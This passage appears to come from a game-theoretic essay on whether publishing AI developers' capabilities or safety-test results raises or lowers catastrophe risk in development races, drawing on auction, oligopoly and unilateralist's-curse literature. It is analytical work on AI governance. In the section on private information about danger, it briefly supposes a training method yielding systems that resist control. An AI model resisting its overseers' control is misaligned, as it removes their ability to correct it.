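For μ of at least 1 + η, setting the formulas for the private and public races against each other shows that publication raises the risk when

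μ > ((1 + η)² + η²)/(3η).

At η = 0.5, the threshold is 1.67. For enmity above about 0.62, the threshold falls below 1 + η, so publication raises the risk throughout the range where the condition applies. The effect of publication then changes sign at a lower μ, where the other formula for the private race holds. At η = 0.9, it changes sign at about μ = 1.44.

Emery-Xu and colleagues print the condition with (η + 1)³ in place of the square. The cube appears to be a mistake. At μ = 2 and η = 0.5, the printed threshold is 2.42, which would make the public race safer, but the risk is 22.9% in the public race and 18.8% in the private one. The cube also appears in their August 2023 preprint and the 2022 draft, so it was not introduced in typesetting. The 2022 draft credits the condition to Armstrong and colleagues, but their 2013 report does not contain it, and the risk formulas in that report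 lead to the square.

### Adding luck

All these results assume that the better performer always wins. With the logistic success function, a developer that cuts safety gains only a somewhat better chance of winning. In Proposition 4, Emery-Xu and colleagues prove that risk always rises with decisiveness in the no-information and private settings, unless the risk is zero. For the public setting, they prove only that a race with almost no luck is riskier than one that is almost all luck.

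In a public race between two equally capable developers, each chooses less safety as decisiveness (m) rises. At full enmity (η = 1), each chooses safety s = 2/m. At lower enmity, winning is worth only ηs more than losing, so safety rises to 2/(ηm). At η = 0.9, safety is 0.56 when decisiveness is 4, 0.32 when it is 7 and 0.11 when it is 20.

Roussel and colleagues find a similar effect in a different model. Two states with a publicly known capability gap each choose between pausing, which is completely safe, and racing, which carries a 15% risk of catastrophe. When the states are less certain about the capability needed to build superintelligence, pausing is rational under a wider range of conditions, because neither can be sure that racing would succeed.

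In the public race, Emery-Xu and colleagues report that risk rises with decisiveness until about 20, then falls slightly. When a little luck remains, the leader has to keep a performance margin over the laggard, and it still sometimes loses. At m = 20, η = 0.9 and a gap of 0.51, the leader chooses a safety level of 0.51 and wins 90% of the time, while the laggard's safety is 0.11. The winner's safety averages 0.47, compared with 0.57 when there is no luck.

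Under Proposition 5, the no-information setting is always safer than the private one, but whether the public setting is safer than the private one depends on decisiveness. In the simulations by Emery-Xu and colleagues, with μ = 1.44 and η = 0.9, the public race is safer when decisiveness is below about 6 and riskier above that. They conclude that making capabilities public helps in the early, uncertain stages of a technology and that secrecy is safer near the end.

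They attribute the switch to two opposing effects. When capabilities are public, developers that learn they are closely matched cut their safety drastically, while those that learn they are far apart compete less, because a laggard that knows it is far behind has little reason to take risks. As decisiveness falls, closely matched developers quickly become more careful, since an edge in performance no longer settles the race. According to this argument, developers with private information respond more slowly because the weak ones still don't know whether they are too far behind to win.

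Both forces are real, but the switch at 6 depends on Proposition 2's formula for safety in the private race, which is only approximate when luck matters. The formula understates that safety, so publicity appears beneficial even when μ is close to zero and there is nothing to publish.

The error is large enough to change the result. The table gives the probability of disaster at μ = 1.44 and η = 0.9. The Proposition 2 figures come from the 2022 draft, as do the public-race figures for cases with luck. (The draft gives an enmity of 0.2 at that point, but its numbers match 0.9, the value in its graph.) The remaining column comes from solving the private race numerically, using the condition that no developer gains by slightly changing its safety.

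| Decisiveness | Private, by Proposition 2 | Private, solved numerically | Public |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 36% | 24% | 31% |
| 7 | 45% | 38% | 47% |
| No luck | 49% | 49% | 49% |

With the corrected figures, the public race is riskier at a decisiveness of both 4 and 7, so the riskier setting no longer changes between those values. Without luck, the two settings are practically tied, because these values of μ and η lie almost exactly where the difference in risk changes sign. The claim about the no-information setting still holds at these values. Its risk is zero at a decisiveness of 4, 7% at 7 and 20% without luck.

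Luck can also make publication raise the risk where it would otherwise lower it. At μ = 1 and η = 0.5, publication lowers the risk from 56% to 42% when there is no luck. At a decisiveness of 6, a numerical solution gives a risk of about 14% in the private race and 19% in the public one. Without luck, a laggard that knows it is behind gives up on winning, so the leader can take much more care. Luck gives even a distant laggard some chance of winning, so it never concedes completely.

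Privacy also has a separate advantage in a noisy race, because not knowing the rival's capability acts like extra luck. A developer can't tell whether a given cut in safety would turn a loss into a win. For closely matched developers at full enmity, the winner's average safety is approximately 2/m + mμ²/32 if capabilities are private and 2/m + mμ²/54 if they are public, as long as nobody reaches full safety. The private race is slightly safer here, and it is also safer at every other level of enmity above zero.

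## What else, besides monotone play, determines the sign of a disclosure policy?

Monotone play doesn't determine whether a disclosure policy lowers or raises risk (its sign), because publication makes some safety races safer and others more dangerous. To see what else matters, we need to separate a rival's reaction to one announcement from the average effect of a policy under which developers always announce what they know, good or bad.

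### One announcement and a policy of announcing

Monotone play and the direction of interaction are usually enough to predict how a rival will react to a single announcement. When a rival learns that a developer is stronger than expected, it raises its own action if their actions are complements and lowers it if they are substitutes.

But a regulator who requires publication can't choose the news. Suppose a developer is strong with probability one half. Publication moves the rival's belief that the developer is strong up to 1 half the time and down to 0 the other half, so the average belief stays at one half. The average equals the prior whatever the prior is, because beliefs that follow the rules of probability must average back to it. If the rival's reactions to good and bad news are equal and opposite, they cancel out. Its average action changes only if the reactions differ in size, which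 depends on *curvature*, or whether the rival's response to its beliefs follows a straight line or bends.

Suppose a developer's rival is equally likely to be strong or weak, and a unit of speed is worth 4 to the developer if the rival is strong and 1 if the rival is weak. The developer's best speed depends on the cost of speed.

| Cost of speed a | Best speed when a unit is worth g | Speed if the rival's type is private | Average speed if it is public |
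|---|---|---|---|
| a²/2 | g | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| a³/3 | √g | 1.58 | 1.5 |
| (2/3)a^(3/2) | g² | 6.25 | 8.5 |

Here a strong rival makes speed more attractive. If we swap the two values so that a strong rival makes speed less attractive, every number in the table stays the same. The direction of this effect determines whether the developer speeds up or slows down when it learns that its rival is strong, but not whether publication raises average speed.

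The curvature of the harm that the actions cause also matters. If harm grows faster than speed, for instance, a policy that makes speed more variable is dangerous even if average speed stays the same. Curvature plays a similar role in the theory of persuasion, where a sender chooses how much to reveal. In *The comparative statics of persuasion* (2022), the sender reveals more when its payoff is more convex in the audience's beliefs.

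### A linear race

A race with straight-line replies shows what is left once we remove the first kind of curvature. Two developers have independent types, each equally likely to be anywhere between 1 and 2. A developer of type t that chooses speed a has the payoff

t·a − a²/2 + b·a·a′,

where a′ is the rival's speed. The parameter b lies between −1 and 1. Speeds are complements if b is positive and substitutes if it is negative.

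A developer's best reply is t plus b times the speed it expects from its rival. If types are private, the average speed m must satisfy m = 1.5 + bm, so it is 1.5/(1 − b), and a developer of type t chooses t + bm. With b = 0.5 that is t + 1.5, and with b = −0.5 it is t − 0.5. Speed rises one for one with capability in both cases. If types are public, solving the two best replies together gives a speed of

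(t + b·t′)/(1 − b²),

where t′ is the rival's type. This also averages 1.5/(1 − b), so publication leaves average speed unchanged.

Individual announcements still have large effects. Suppose only developer 2 publishes its type, and that type is 2, the highest possible. Developer 1 then speeds up by 1/3 if b = 0.5 and slows down by 1/3 if b = −0.5. If the published type is instead 1, the lowest possible, both changes have the same size but the opposite direction.

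Publication does change the gap between the developers' speeds, which is t₁ − t₂ if types are private and (t₁ − t₂)/(1 + b) if they are public. The average gap in type is 1/3, and the faster developer's speed exceeds the average of the two speeds by half the speed gap, so its expected speed is 1.5/(1 − b) + 1/6 in the private race and 1.5/(1 − b) + 1/(6(1 + b)) in the public one.

| | Complements (b = 0.5), private | Complements, public | Substitutes (b = −0.5), private | Substitutes, public |
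|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average speed | 3 | 3 | 1 | 1 |
| Expected speed of the faster developer | 3.167 | 3.111 | 1.167 | 1.333 |
| Variance of total speed | 0.167 | 0.667 | 0.167 | 0.074 |
| Each developer's expected payoff | 4.542 | 4.593 | 0.542 | 0.593 |

With complements, a strong developer slows down when it learns its rival is weak, while the weak one speeds up to keep pace. Developers of types 2 and 1 choose speeds of 3.5 and 2.5 when types are private, but 3.33 and 2.67 when types are public. With substitutes, the strong developer speeds up and the weak one slows down, so making types public changes their speeds from 1.5 and 0.5 to 2 and 0.

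Total speed behaves in the opposite way. In the public race it equals (t₁ + t₂)/(1 − b). With complements, two strong developers who know each other's strength push each other to a speed of 4, compared with 3.5 in the private race, while two weak ones each slow from 2.5 to 2. This quadruples the variance of total speed. With substitutes, two strong developers hold each other back, and total speed varies less than in the private race.

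*Information Design with Elicitation and Strategic Coordination* (2023) describes a similar pattern in pricing. When prices are complements and firms share information about their private demand, their prices move together, but when actions are substitutes, the information designer wants them to move apart as much as possible.

The results don't require types to be independent. If a developer's forecast of its rival's type is linear in its own type and the types have correlation ρ, publication multiplies the gap by (1 − bρ)/(1 + b) and total speed's deviations from its mean by (1 − bρ)/(1 − b). For any correlation strictly between −1 and 1, publication still narrows the gap and raises the variance of total speed with complements, and does the reverse with substitutes. At b = 0.5, it cuts the gap by a third if types are independent and by half if their correlation is 0.5.

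### Which outcome causes the harm

In the linear race, the sign of a disclosure policy also depends on how the planner measures harm. A planner concerned about the frontier measures harm by the speed of the faster developer. A planner concerned about total activity, perhaps because every project can have accidents, measures it by the square of total speed. With complements, making types public lowers the first measure from 3.167 to 3.111 but raises the second from 36.17 to 36.67. With substitutes, it raises the first measure from 1.167 to 1.333 and lowers the average squared total speed from 4.17 to 4.07. A third planner, for whom harm is proportional to total speed, would be indifferent to whether types were public.

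Harm may also occur only when total speed passes some limit, for example because the two projects together overwhelm their inspectors. With b = 0.5, total speed lies between 5 and 7 if types are private and between 4 and 8 if they are public. If disaster strikes whenever the total exceeds 7, publication raises the probability of disaster from zero to 12.5%. If the limit is 5, publication lowers the probability from 100% to 87.5%. Publication makes total speed more variable, which raises the risk when the race is normally safe and lowers it when the race is normally unsafe. The cap on safety in the safety race, which makes publication riskier when capabilities vary widely, is also a kind of curvature.

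We can't infer the sign from the developers' own preferences either. In equilibrium, each developer's payoff is half the square of its speed, and publication makes that speed more variable whether speeds are complements or substitutes. Both developers therefore gain on average from publication in either case, but the frontier planner favors it in only one.

### Information sharing between firms

Economists have studied much the same problem in oligopolies since the 1980s, asking whether firms gain by telling one another about their costs or demand. In *Information sharing in oligopoly*, Currarini and Feri describe Michael Raith's general model, which has quadratic profits and normally distributed uncertainty, and in which firms decide whether to share before they learn anything. If each firm knows its own circumstances exactly, or if firms' circumstances and signals are independent, committing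 to disclose is a dominant strategy and pooling everyone's information raises profits. Both results hold for complements and substitutes, which fits the payoffs in the linear race.

The incentives can change if firms are uncertain about something that affects all of them, such as total demand. A firm that discloses then helps its rivals understand their own prospects as well as its behaviour. This benefits the discloser with complements but hurts it with substitutes, where Currarini and Feri report that concealment becomes the dominant strategy. Li (1985), in *Cournot oligopoly with information sharing*, found that firms that choose quantities reveal everything about firm-specific parameters and nothing about a common one. Gal-Or (1986), in *Information Transmission*, found that the incentives of two firms reverse when they are uncertain about private costs instead of common demand.

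*Exchange of Cost Information in Oligopoly* (Shapiro, 1986) contains the closest parallel to the linear race with substitutes. In its model, firms choose quantities, demand is linear and each firm's cost is private. Sharing costs shifts production towards low-cost firms and raises both expected profits and total welfare. But it also makes total output less variable, which hurts consumers because their surplus grows with the square of total output. The planner who fears total activity counts that square as a loss, and so would welcome the lower variability.

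The OECD background note *Information Sharing in Competition Policy* (2026) repeats this finding for competition authorities and adds that the effect on consumers depends on what firms compete over, what they are uncertain about, and who knows what.

Vives, in *Information sharing*, offers a rough rule for cases without collusion: sharing tends to raise welfare when firms compete in quantities and lower it when they compete in prices. We can't apply this rule to AI races just by checking whether speeds are substitutes, as quantities typically are, or complements, as prices typically are, because it also depends on how consumers gain from output and variety. For example, Vives explains that a price-setting firm that knows demand better can extract more from its customers, which has no counterpart in the risk of a disaster. Even for ordinary markets, he notes an exception when price-setting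 firms are uncertain about a cost they have in common.

### Same behaviour, opposite value

Two games can produce identical behaviour and still differ on whether public information helps, as Angeletos and Pavan (2007) show in *Efficient Use of Information and Social Value of Information*. Their model has a very large number of small agents with quadratic payoffs, and its equilibrium is unique. Each agent sees a private signal and a public signal of the same unknown quantity θ, both with normally distributed errors. Because the signals are about a common unknown rather than rivals' types, the results don't carry over directly to published capabilities.

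Let α be the slope of an agent's best reply to the average action, and let δ be the weight the agent would put on public information if it only wanted to estimate θ. In equilibrium, the agent puts a weight of δ/(1 − α(1 − δ)) on public information. If δ is 0.5, this weight is 0.67 when α = 0.5 and 0.4 when α = −0.5. When actions are complements (α > 0), agents put more weight on the public signal because it helps them predict one another, so its errors shift all their actions in the same direction. When actions are substitutes (α < 0), agents rely more on private signals, and their actions are more dispersed.

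Suppose an agent that chooses action k has the payoff

−(1 − r)(k − θ)² − r(k − K)²,

where K is the average action. It wants to be close to θ and also close to everyone else. Take r = 0.75 and suppose that at first the agents know nothing about θ except their private signals. Adding a public signal one eighth as precise as each private one cuts the average loss by a third.

A second game adds r times the variance of all agents' actions to everybody's payoff. No single agent can affect that variance, so everyone behaves as before. But the same public signal now increases the average loss by a third. The added term cancels the social benefit of agents staying close together, so they put too much weight on a crude signal for no collective gain. This game is the "beauty contest" of Morris and Shin, which Angeletos and Pavan use as their example of excessive coordination. A planner could not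 tell which of the two games the agents were playing by observing their actions, however precisely.

Information can do harm even when agents don't interact strategically. In another of their examples, adapted here to a race, a developer that chooses speed a gains θa at a cost of a²/2, but a fraction λ of the gain comes at others' expense. The developer sets its speed equal to its estimate of θ, so better information makes its speed vary more. Each extra unit of variance adds 1 − λ to the social gain and 1/2 to the cost, which changes welfare by 1/2 − λ. Better information about θ, whether public or private, therefore lowers welfare if more than half of the developer's gain comes at others' expense.

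In later work on quadratic games, *On the Pettis Integral Approach to Large Population Games* (2024) finds that full, partial or no disclosure can be optimal, depending on the planner's objective and how strongly agents respond to one another. *LQG Information Design* (2023) studies such games when agents interact through a network and share a common unknown. On a star-shaped network, full disclosure is optimal when the interaction parameter is high enough or low enough, but not in between.

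Publication may also change what developers try to find out on their own. If private information is fixed, more precise public information can reduce total profit only when actions are strong substitutes. *Impacts of Public Information on Flexible Information Acquisition* (2022) shows that when players choose what to learn, this can happen only when actions are strong complements. A regulator who ignored developers' efforts to gather intelligence could therefore misjudge which races are ones where disclosure can reduce total profit.

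### When developers learn more about themselves

Most of these results rely on quadratic payoffs. In *Bayesian comparative statics*, Mekonnen and Leal Vizcaíno (2022) relax that assumption for games with complements, in which a higher type also favours higher actions. They study how more precise signals change the distribution of equilibrium actions. Citing Roux and Sobel, they note that monotone strategies alone aren't enough to show that actions become more dispersed.

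The extra condition concerns the marginal payoff, the gain from a slightly higher action. If this gain is convex in each player's action and complementarities strengthen as actions rise, better information makes actions more dispersed and raises their average. If the gain is concave and complementarities weaken as actions rise, better information still makes actions more dispersed but lowers their average. Quadratic payoffs satisfy both sets of conditions, so better information increases dispersion without changing the average.

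In their model, each player's signal is about its own type, and signals are independent given the types. The theorem therefore applies when developers move from no information to private information, but not when they publish what they know to rivals. In the linear race with b = 0.5, developers that don't know their own types both choose a speed of 3. Once each privately learns its type, speeds spread out around 3, and the expected speed of the faster developer rises to 3.167.

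Publication then raises the variance of each developer's speed further, from 0.083 to 0.185, but the expected speed of the faster one falls to 3.111. The two speeds now move together, so the gap between them shrinks even though each varies more. Knowing how a policy affects the spread of one developer's actions therefore isn't enough to determine its effect on the frontier.

Mekonnen and Leal Vizcaíno also give conditions under which a planner should want players to have as much information as possible, or none. The planner who fears total activity meets their conditions for none. The one who fears the frontier falls outside them, because a faster rival makes an increase in a developer's own speed less likely to push the frontier forward. (This planner would also prefer ignorance in the linear race, where developers without information never pull apart.)

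### Which equilibrium the developers play

The linear race has one equilibrium in each information setting, so we can compare the two directly. We can't do this in other races. Mekonnen and Leal Vizcaíno's theorem shows only that for every monotone equilibrium under one information structure, there is a suitable one under the other. It gives a definite comparison between the two greatest equilibria or the two least ones, but developers who play the greatest or least equilibrium under one structure may not do so under the other.

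In the original rush-or-care example, when types are private, there is an equilibrium in which strong developers rush and weak ones take care, so half of all developers rush. If types become public, it is an equilibrium for both developers to rush, and also for both to take care, whatever their types. Publication could therefore end all rushing or make it universal, depending on what developers come to expect of each other.

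Disclosure can influence those expectations. According to the OECD, Denmark's government began publishing individual firms' transaction prices for ready-mixed concrete in three regions, hoping to strengthen competition. Average prices of the reported grades rose by 15–20% within a year, and an academic analysis concluded that transparency had probably weakened competition. The same mechanism could help a safety regulator, since weaker competition between AI developers might make them less hasty.

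The effect of partial disclosure need not lie between the effects of no disclosure and full disclosure. In the linear race it does, since publishing only one developer's type gives an expected frontier speed between the private and public figures (3.144 with b = 0.5). But the OECD also cites a study by Byrne and colleagues of Australian petrol retailers, one of which lost access to a price-sharing platform that its rivals still used. Margins rose because the retailer, unable to see its rivals' prices, was committed to pricing higher.

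### A checklist

To predict the sign of a disclosure policy, a regulator would need to establish:

1. Which action rises with capability: performance, safety or both.
2. Whether actions are complements or substitutes for the developers in question, which in a contest can depend on who is ahead.
3. How the size of a rival's reaction to good news compares with its reaction to equally surprising bad news. Caps, rising marginal costs and the option of dropping out can all make the two differ.
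4. Which outcome causes the harm, such as the speed of the frontier, the total amount of activity or the winner's safety, and whether harm grows in proportion to it, faster than it or only past a limit.
5. Which equilibrium developers play now, and whether publication would lead them to expect a different one.

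## What if developers have private information about danger instead of capability?

Capability is mostly a *private value*. If a developer turns out to have better researchers than its rival thought, that doesn't change how good the rival's own researchers are. Evidence of danger concerns everyone, which makes danger what auction theorists call a *common value*. If one developer's tests show that a training method produces systems that resist control, a rival using the same method has the same problem, whether or not it has run the tests. *Competitive Bidding in Auctions with Private and Common Values* (Goeree and Offerman, 1999) uses the textbook example of a common value, the right to drill for oil. The oil is worth roughly the same to every bidder, but each has only its own estimate of how much there is.

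A rival's capability matters to a developer only because it affects what the rival will do, but a rival's test results would matter even if the rival did nothing, because they would change the developer's view of its own project. Athey's model allows for this, since a player's payoff may depend directly on other players' types.

Developers' signals of a common danger are naturally affiliated because they all depend on the same fact, even if the developers test independently and make independent errors.

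### A deployment example

Suppose a new technology is either safe or dangerous, with equal odds. Each of two developers privately receives a good or a bad signal, which is right 80% of the time, and then decides whether to deploy. If the technology is safe, a developer that deploys alone gets 1, and two that both deploy get 0.5 each. If it is dangerous, any deployment costs both developers L, and a second deployment adds no further harm. (*Racing to Ruin*, a 2026 model of research under the threat of disaster, makes a similar assumption: *Racing to Ruin* (2026) lets only the leader's technology determine the danger.)

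The table shows what a developer gains by deploying instead of holding back.

| | Technology is safe | Technology is dangerous |
|---|---|---|
| Rival deploys | 0.5 | 0 |
| Rival holds back | 1 | −L |

The zero is there because a developer whose rival has deployed a dangerous system loses L whatever it does.

Now suppose the rival deploys only on a good signal. If the technology is safe, the rival deploys 80% of the time, so the average gain from deploying is 0.8 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 1 = 0.6. If it is dangerous, the rival holds back 80% of the time, so the average loss is 0.8L. A developer with a good signal thinks the technology is safe with probability 0.8, and one with a bad signal puts that probability at 0.2. Their net gains from deploying are

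good signal: 0.8 × 0.6 − 0.2 × 0.8L = 0.48 − 0.16L

bad signal: 0.2 × 0.6 − 0.8 × 0.8L = 0.12 − 0.64L.

The first is positive when L is below 3, and the second is negative when L is above 0.1875, so deploying only on a good signal is an equilibrium when L is between 0.1875 and 3. In the dangerous state, both signals are correct 64% of the time. In the other 36% of cases, at least one developer deploys the dangerous technology, even though each signal is wrong only 20% of the time.

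### Cutoff strategies

If we rank reassuring evidence above alarming evidence, and deploying above holding back, a monotone strategy is a *cutoff* rule under which a developer deploys only if the evidence of danger is weak enough. In this example, every best reply is a cutoff rule, whatever the rival does. The developers' signals are independent given whether the technology is safe, so a developer's own signal changes only the weights on the two columns of the table. More reassuring evidence puts more weight on the column where deploying is better than holding back. Every equilibrium is therefore monotone, as in the effort race.

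The same holds when evidence varies in strength. Let t be the probability of safety that a developer infers from its own tests, and suppose t has density 2t if the technology is safe and 2(1 − t) if it is dangerous. At L = 2, a developer with no rival would deploy whenever t exceeds 0.67. With a rival, if both developers use the same cutoff, the equilibrium cutoff is about 0.71.

In another, much worse equilibrium, both developers always deploy. This equilibrium is trivially monotone and exists for any L. If the rival is certain to deploy, L drops out of the comparison, and a developer prefers half a prize that might turn out to be safe to nothing. Tan (2025), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, calls this the cancellation effect and concludes that in a race to artificial general intelligence, a larger shared catastrophe does not deter anyone from deploying. However,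 Tan treats the opponent's acceleration as the default, and the cancellation is complete only if the opponent is certain to deploy. If a developer thinks its rival may hold back, L still matters because the developer's own restraint might avoid a disaster.

### Making the signals public

Publishing both signals gives the developers a common estimate of the danger. The technology is safe with probability 94% after two good signals, 50% after conflicting signals and 6% after two bad ones. We consider L between 1 and 3.

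After two good signals, each developer does best to deploy, whatever the other does. After conflicting signals, the right choice depends on the rival. If the rival holds back, deploying brings 0.5 × 1 − 0.5L, which is negative, so restraint by both is an equilibrium. If the rival deploys, joining it brings 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25 at no extra cost, so joint deployment is an equilibrium too. (Even after two bad signals, joint deployment is technically an equilibrium, though each developer would have to expect the other to release something that is almost certainly dangerous.)

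At L = 2, the possible outcomes compare as follows.

| Signals and behaviour | Chance that somebody deploys if the technology is dangerous | Each developer's expected payoff |
|---|---|---|
| Private; deploy only on a good signal | 36% | −0.12 |
| Public; restraint after conflicting or bad signals | 4% | +0.12 |
| Public; joint deployment after conflicting signals, restraint after two bad ones | 36% | −0.12 |
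| Private or public; always deploy | 100% | −0.75 |

Publishing the signals can thus cut the risk from 36% to 4% or leave it at 36%, depending on whether developers respond to conflicting signals by both holding back or both deploying. If both deploy, disasters happen in the same cases as before, because the developer with the good signal would have deployed alone had the signals stayed private. Restraint also reduces how often a safe technology is deployed, from 96% of the time to 64%, but at L = 2 both developers are still better off with restraint.

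Restraint is more fragile when the disaster is only slightly worse than the prize. After conflicting signals, a developer prefers to deploy if it thinks its rival will do so with probability above (2L − 2)/(2L − 1), where L is the loss from disaster relative to the prize. That threshold is 29% at L = 1.2, 67% at L = 2 and 80% at L = 3. Tan describes a model by Abraham, Kavner and Moon in which cooperation likewise becomes stable once the loss from a misaligned system exceeds the advantage of moving first.

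Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, find the same kind of multiple equilibria in a race that unfolds over time. Two firms choose how fast to advance while safety research progresses at a fixed rate, and disaster becomes possible when the leading firm gets ahead of safety research. When the hazard is low, racing is an equilibrium and lasting joint restraint (pacing) is not. At intermediate hazards, both are equilibria, and when the hazard is high, racing is no longer an equilibrium. The deployment example has no counterpart to this last result, because a developer whose rival has already deployed can't reduce the danger, while a leading firm in Fudenberg and Koh's model can reduce it by pausing.

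A regulator who orders publication must therefore also settle what developers expect of one another when the results conflict. A rule that one failed test delays everyone would do this if developers believed it. Liability would also work if each deployer of a dangerous system had to pay an additional penalty of its own of more than 0.5. Joining a rival after conflicting signals would then no longer be worthwhile, and restraint would be the only equilibrium left. Unlike L, the penalty doesn't cancel out when a developer compares deploying with holding back, because holding back avoids it.

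### The winner's curse

In a common-value auction, the highest bidder tends to be the one that overestimated the value most. This is the *winner's curse*, and sensible bidders allow for it by bidding less than their own estimates suggest. The deployment example has the same feature. A developer with a good signal thinks the technology is safe with probability 80%. But it gets the full prize only if its rival doesn't deploy, in which case the rival must have had a bad signal, and the probability that the technology is safe falls to 50%.

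Developers can therefore be more careful when their signals are private than when they are public. *Negative results in science* (Bobtcheff, Levy and Mariotti, 2021) studies two players who compete to be first to invest in a project of unknown quality. Only the first to invest can profit, and only if the project is good. While they wait, each runs its own tests, which may reveal that the project is bad, and a player that learns this quits. If quitting is public, a player whose rival is still in the race knows that neither of them has found a problem. If quitting is private, a player can't tell whether its rival is still waiting or has found a problem and left, so it waits longer to collect more evidence of its own.

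Suppose the project is good with probability 0.5, and investing costs 80% of what a successful project pays. The players fear being overtaken, so they invest as soon as they expect to break even, which is when they are 80% sure the project is good. Two sets of clean public tests make them that sure in half the time one private set takes, so the earliest investment comes twice as late when results are private.

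Players expect no profit under either secrecy or disclosure, so they have no preference between them. But a planner who minds failed projects more than the players do prefers secrecy, because it leads to later investment. Bobtcheff and colleagues take this as an argument against requiring publication of negative results where competition is severe. They recommend softening winner-takes-all competition before regulating transparency. Goeree and Offerman find a related effect in auctions, where bidders bid more aggressively when the seller publishes information about the common value, because they have less to fear from the winner's curse.

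This is consistent with the fall from 36% to 4% in the deployment example. In that example, the developers already have all the evidence they will get, so sharing it can only improve what they know. In the investment race, they choose how much evidence to wait for, and sharing leads them to stop sooner.

The inference also depends on what rivals can see. In Moscarini and Squintani (2010), *Competitive experimentation with private information*, two firms race towards an invention. Each has private information about how quickly the invention is likely to arrive, and sees only whether the other firm has left the race. A rival's decision to stay is therefore evidence that the invention will arrive sooner.

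### The unilateralist's curse

Developers can deploy too much even when none of them is self-interested. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) considers agents who care only about the common good, each able to take a step that affects everybody. If each acts on its own estimate of the step's value, the most optimistic agent may take the step even if all the others think it harmful. For example, many people in Australia could have introduced wild rabbits in 1859, and one grazier, Thomas Austin, did so, thinking a few could do little harm.

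If each of N agents wrongly approves of a harmful step with probability p, the chance that somebody takes it is 1 − (1 − p)^N. With p = 0.2, the chance is 20% for one agent, 36% for two and 67% for five. The 36% in the deployment example comes from this formula with N = 2.

Bostrom and colleagues point out that rational agents can correct for the curse without communicating, much as bidders correct for the winner's curse. An agent's choice matters only if nobody else acts, so the agent should estimate the step's value on the assumption that everyone else has decided against it. In their model, where the true values and the estimation errors both follow a standard normal distribution, a single agent should act on any estimate above 0. With two agents, each should require an estimate of at least 0.54, and with four, each should require at least 1.

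The essay *Rational unilateralists aren't so cursed* develops this point with good and bad signals. When three or more altruists want to act only if the step is more likely good than bad, always acting on a good signal is not an equilibrium. With 15 altruists and signals that are right 75% of the time, an altruist with a good signal acts only about 15% of the time in the essay's symmetric equilibrium.

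Rivalry undoes much of this correction. Suppose the two developers in the deployment example cared only about their combined payoff, which is 1 if anybody deploys a safe technology and −2L if anybody deploys a dangerous one. The choice of a developer with a good signal would then matter only if the other had a bad signal. In that case deploying is worth 0.5 × 1 − 0.5 × 2L, which is negative once L exceeds 0.5. Rivals keep deploying on a good signal until L reaches 3. A developer that cares about the combined payoff gains nothing by joining a deployment that is going ahead anyway, but a rival gains half the prize. The rival therefore also has to weigh the case in which both signals are good, which is the more likely one (68%).

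The remedies also work less well for rivals than for altruists. Bostrom and colleagues discuss a norm that gives the decision to a single agent, such as the tallest. In the example, this would cut the risk from 36% to 20%. Altruists would not object to the norm at L = 1, but a rival with a good signal would gain 0.32 by breaking it. Pooling information is the remedy they would try first. Once it is pooled, altruists have no reason to deploy after conflicting signals, but rivals have two equilibria.

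If the developers share the prize, splitting the value of a safe deployment equally no matter who makes it, the limit on L falls from 3 to 0.5, the same as for altruists. Each developer then counts half of the total gain and half of the total harm, so it weighs the two correctly.

If the developers instead kept competing for the prize but each counted the harm to both, the limit would fall only to 1.5. How much of the excess we blame on the prize therefore depends on the order in which we remove the two causes: all of it if the prize contest goes first, and 40% if it goes second. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) reports a similar pattern for the speed of development in a calibrated model with three labs. Removing the contest closes over 90% of the gap between racing and coordination if it comes first, but 39% if the labs already take the whole hazard into account.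 (Under another calibration, in which labs are less likely to go at full speed, the figures are 69% and 20%.)

### Developers that know both capability and danger

A real developer knows something about both capability and danger, so its type has two dimensions. Let v be the value of a safe deployment to a developer that deploys alone, and suppose more capable developers have a higher v. In the deployment example, a developer deploys if v times its odds of safety exceeds some cutoff. The odds are 4 to 1 after a good signal and 1 to 4 after a bad one. A developer with v = 16 and a bad signal therefore has the same incentive to deploy as one with v = 1 and a good signal.

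Developers are still more likely to deploy when their capability is higher or their evidence is more reassuring, holding the other fixed. But an observer can no longer infer either one from the decision to deploy. Suppose v is 1 or 16 with equal probability, independently of everything else, and L = 2.75. In one equilibrium, developers with v = 1 deploy only on a good signal, while those with v = 16 always deploy. If a developer whose v is unknown deploys, the observer's probability that the technology is safe rises from 50% to 60%. If the developer then proves that its v is 1, the probability rises to 80%. If it instead proves that its v is 16, the probability falls back to 50%, because it would have deployed whatever its signal. Disclosing capability therefore changes what others can learn about danger from the same decision.

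Developers can at least be ranked in a single order here, by v times the odds, which isn't possible for the players in some other games. Goeree and Offerman give an example with two bidders, each of whom privately knows its own cost and one signal of a common value. The object is worth the average of the two signals, minus the winner's cost. The natural index of a bidder's strength is half its own signal minus its cost. Signals are near 200 or near 400, and costs are near 0 or near 100.

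A bidder with an index just below 100 has a high signal and a high cost, and one just above 100 has a low signal and a low cost. As a bidder's index rises from 100 to 101, the rivals it would beat come to include those with low costs and low signals, whose presence is bad news about the object. The expected value of winning falls from about 250 to about 235, so bids can't rise with the index throughout. Goeree and Offerman restore the ordering by assuming log-concave densities, which rule out such clusters. (The same condition kept safety rising with capability in the safety race.)

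But ordered bids don't guarantee that the best bidder wins. A moderately strong bidder with an over-optimistic signal can beat a stronger one with a realistic signal. *Efficient Auctions* (Dasgupta and Maskin, 2000) shows that no auction can avoid such misallocation in general when information has several dimensions. Similarly, the first developer to deploy in an AI race may just be the one whose tests missed a safety problem.

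This problem can even prevent an equilibrium from existing. In Jackson (2005), *Non-Existence of Equilibrium in Vickrey, Second-Price, and English Auctions*, each bidder knows its private value and has a signal of the common value that is either perfectly informative or useless. A bidder with the lowest private value and a useless signal should bid close to zero, because if it wins with a middling bid, its rival has almost certainly learned that the object is bad. But near zero, the bidder competes with rivals who also have useless signals. The object is worth much more than zero to them on average, so each wants to outbid the other, and there is no bid the bidder is willing to make. Jackson shows that this rules out any symmetric equilibrium, however little weight the bidders put on one of the two values, as long as useless signals are rare and the possible private values are close together.

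With finitely many possible bids, an equilibrium in randomised strategies always exists. The choice between deploying and holding back is also finite, so in AI races, whether an equilibrium exists is less of a concern than whether it is monotone. Vives and Van Zandt's result for games with complements also covers multidimensional types, but deployment decisions are not always complements. At L = 2, a rival's deployment makes deploying more attractive after conflicting signals but less attractive after two good ones.

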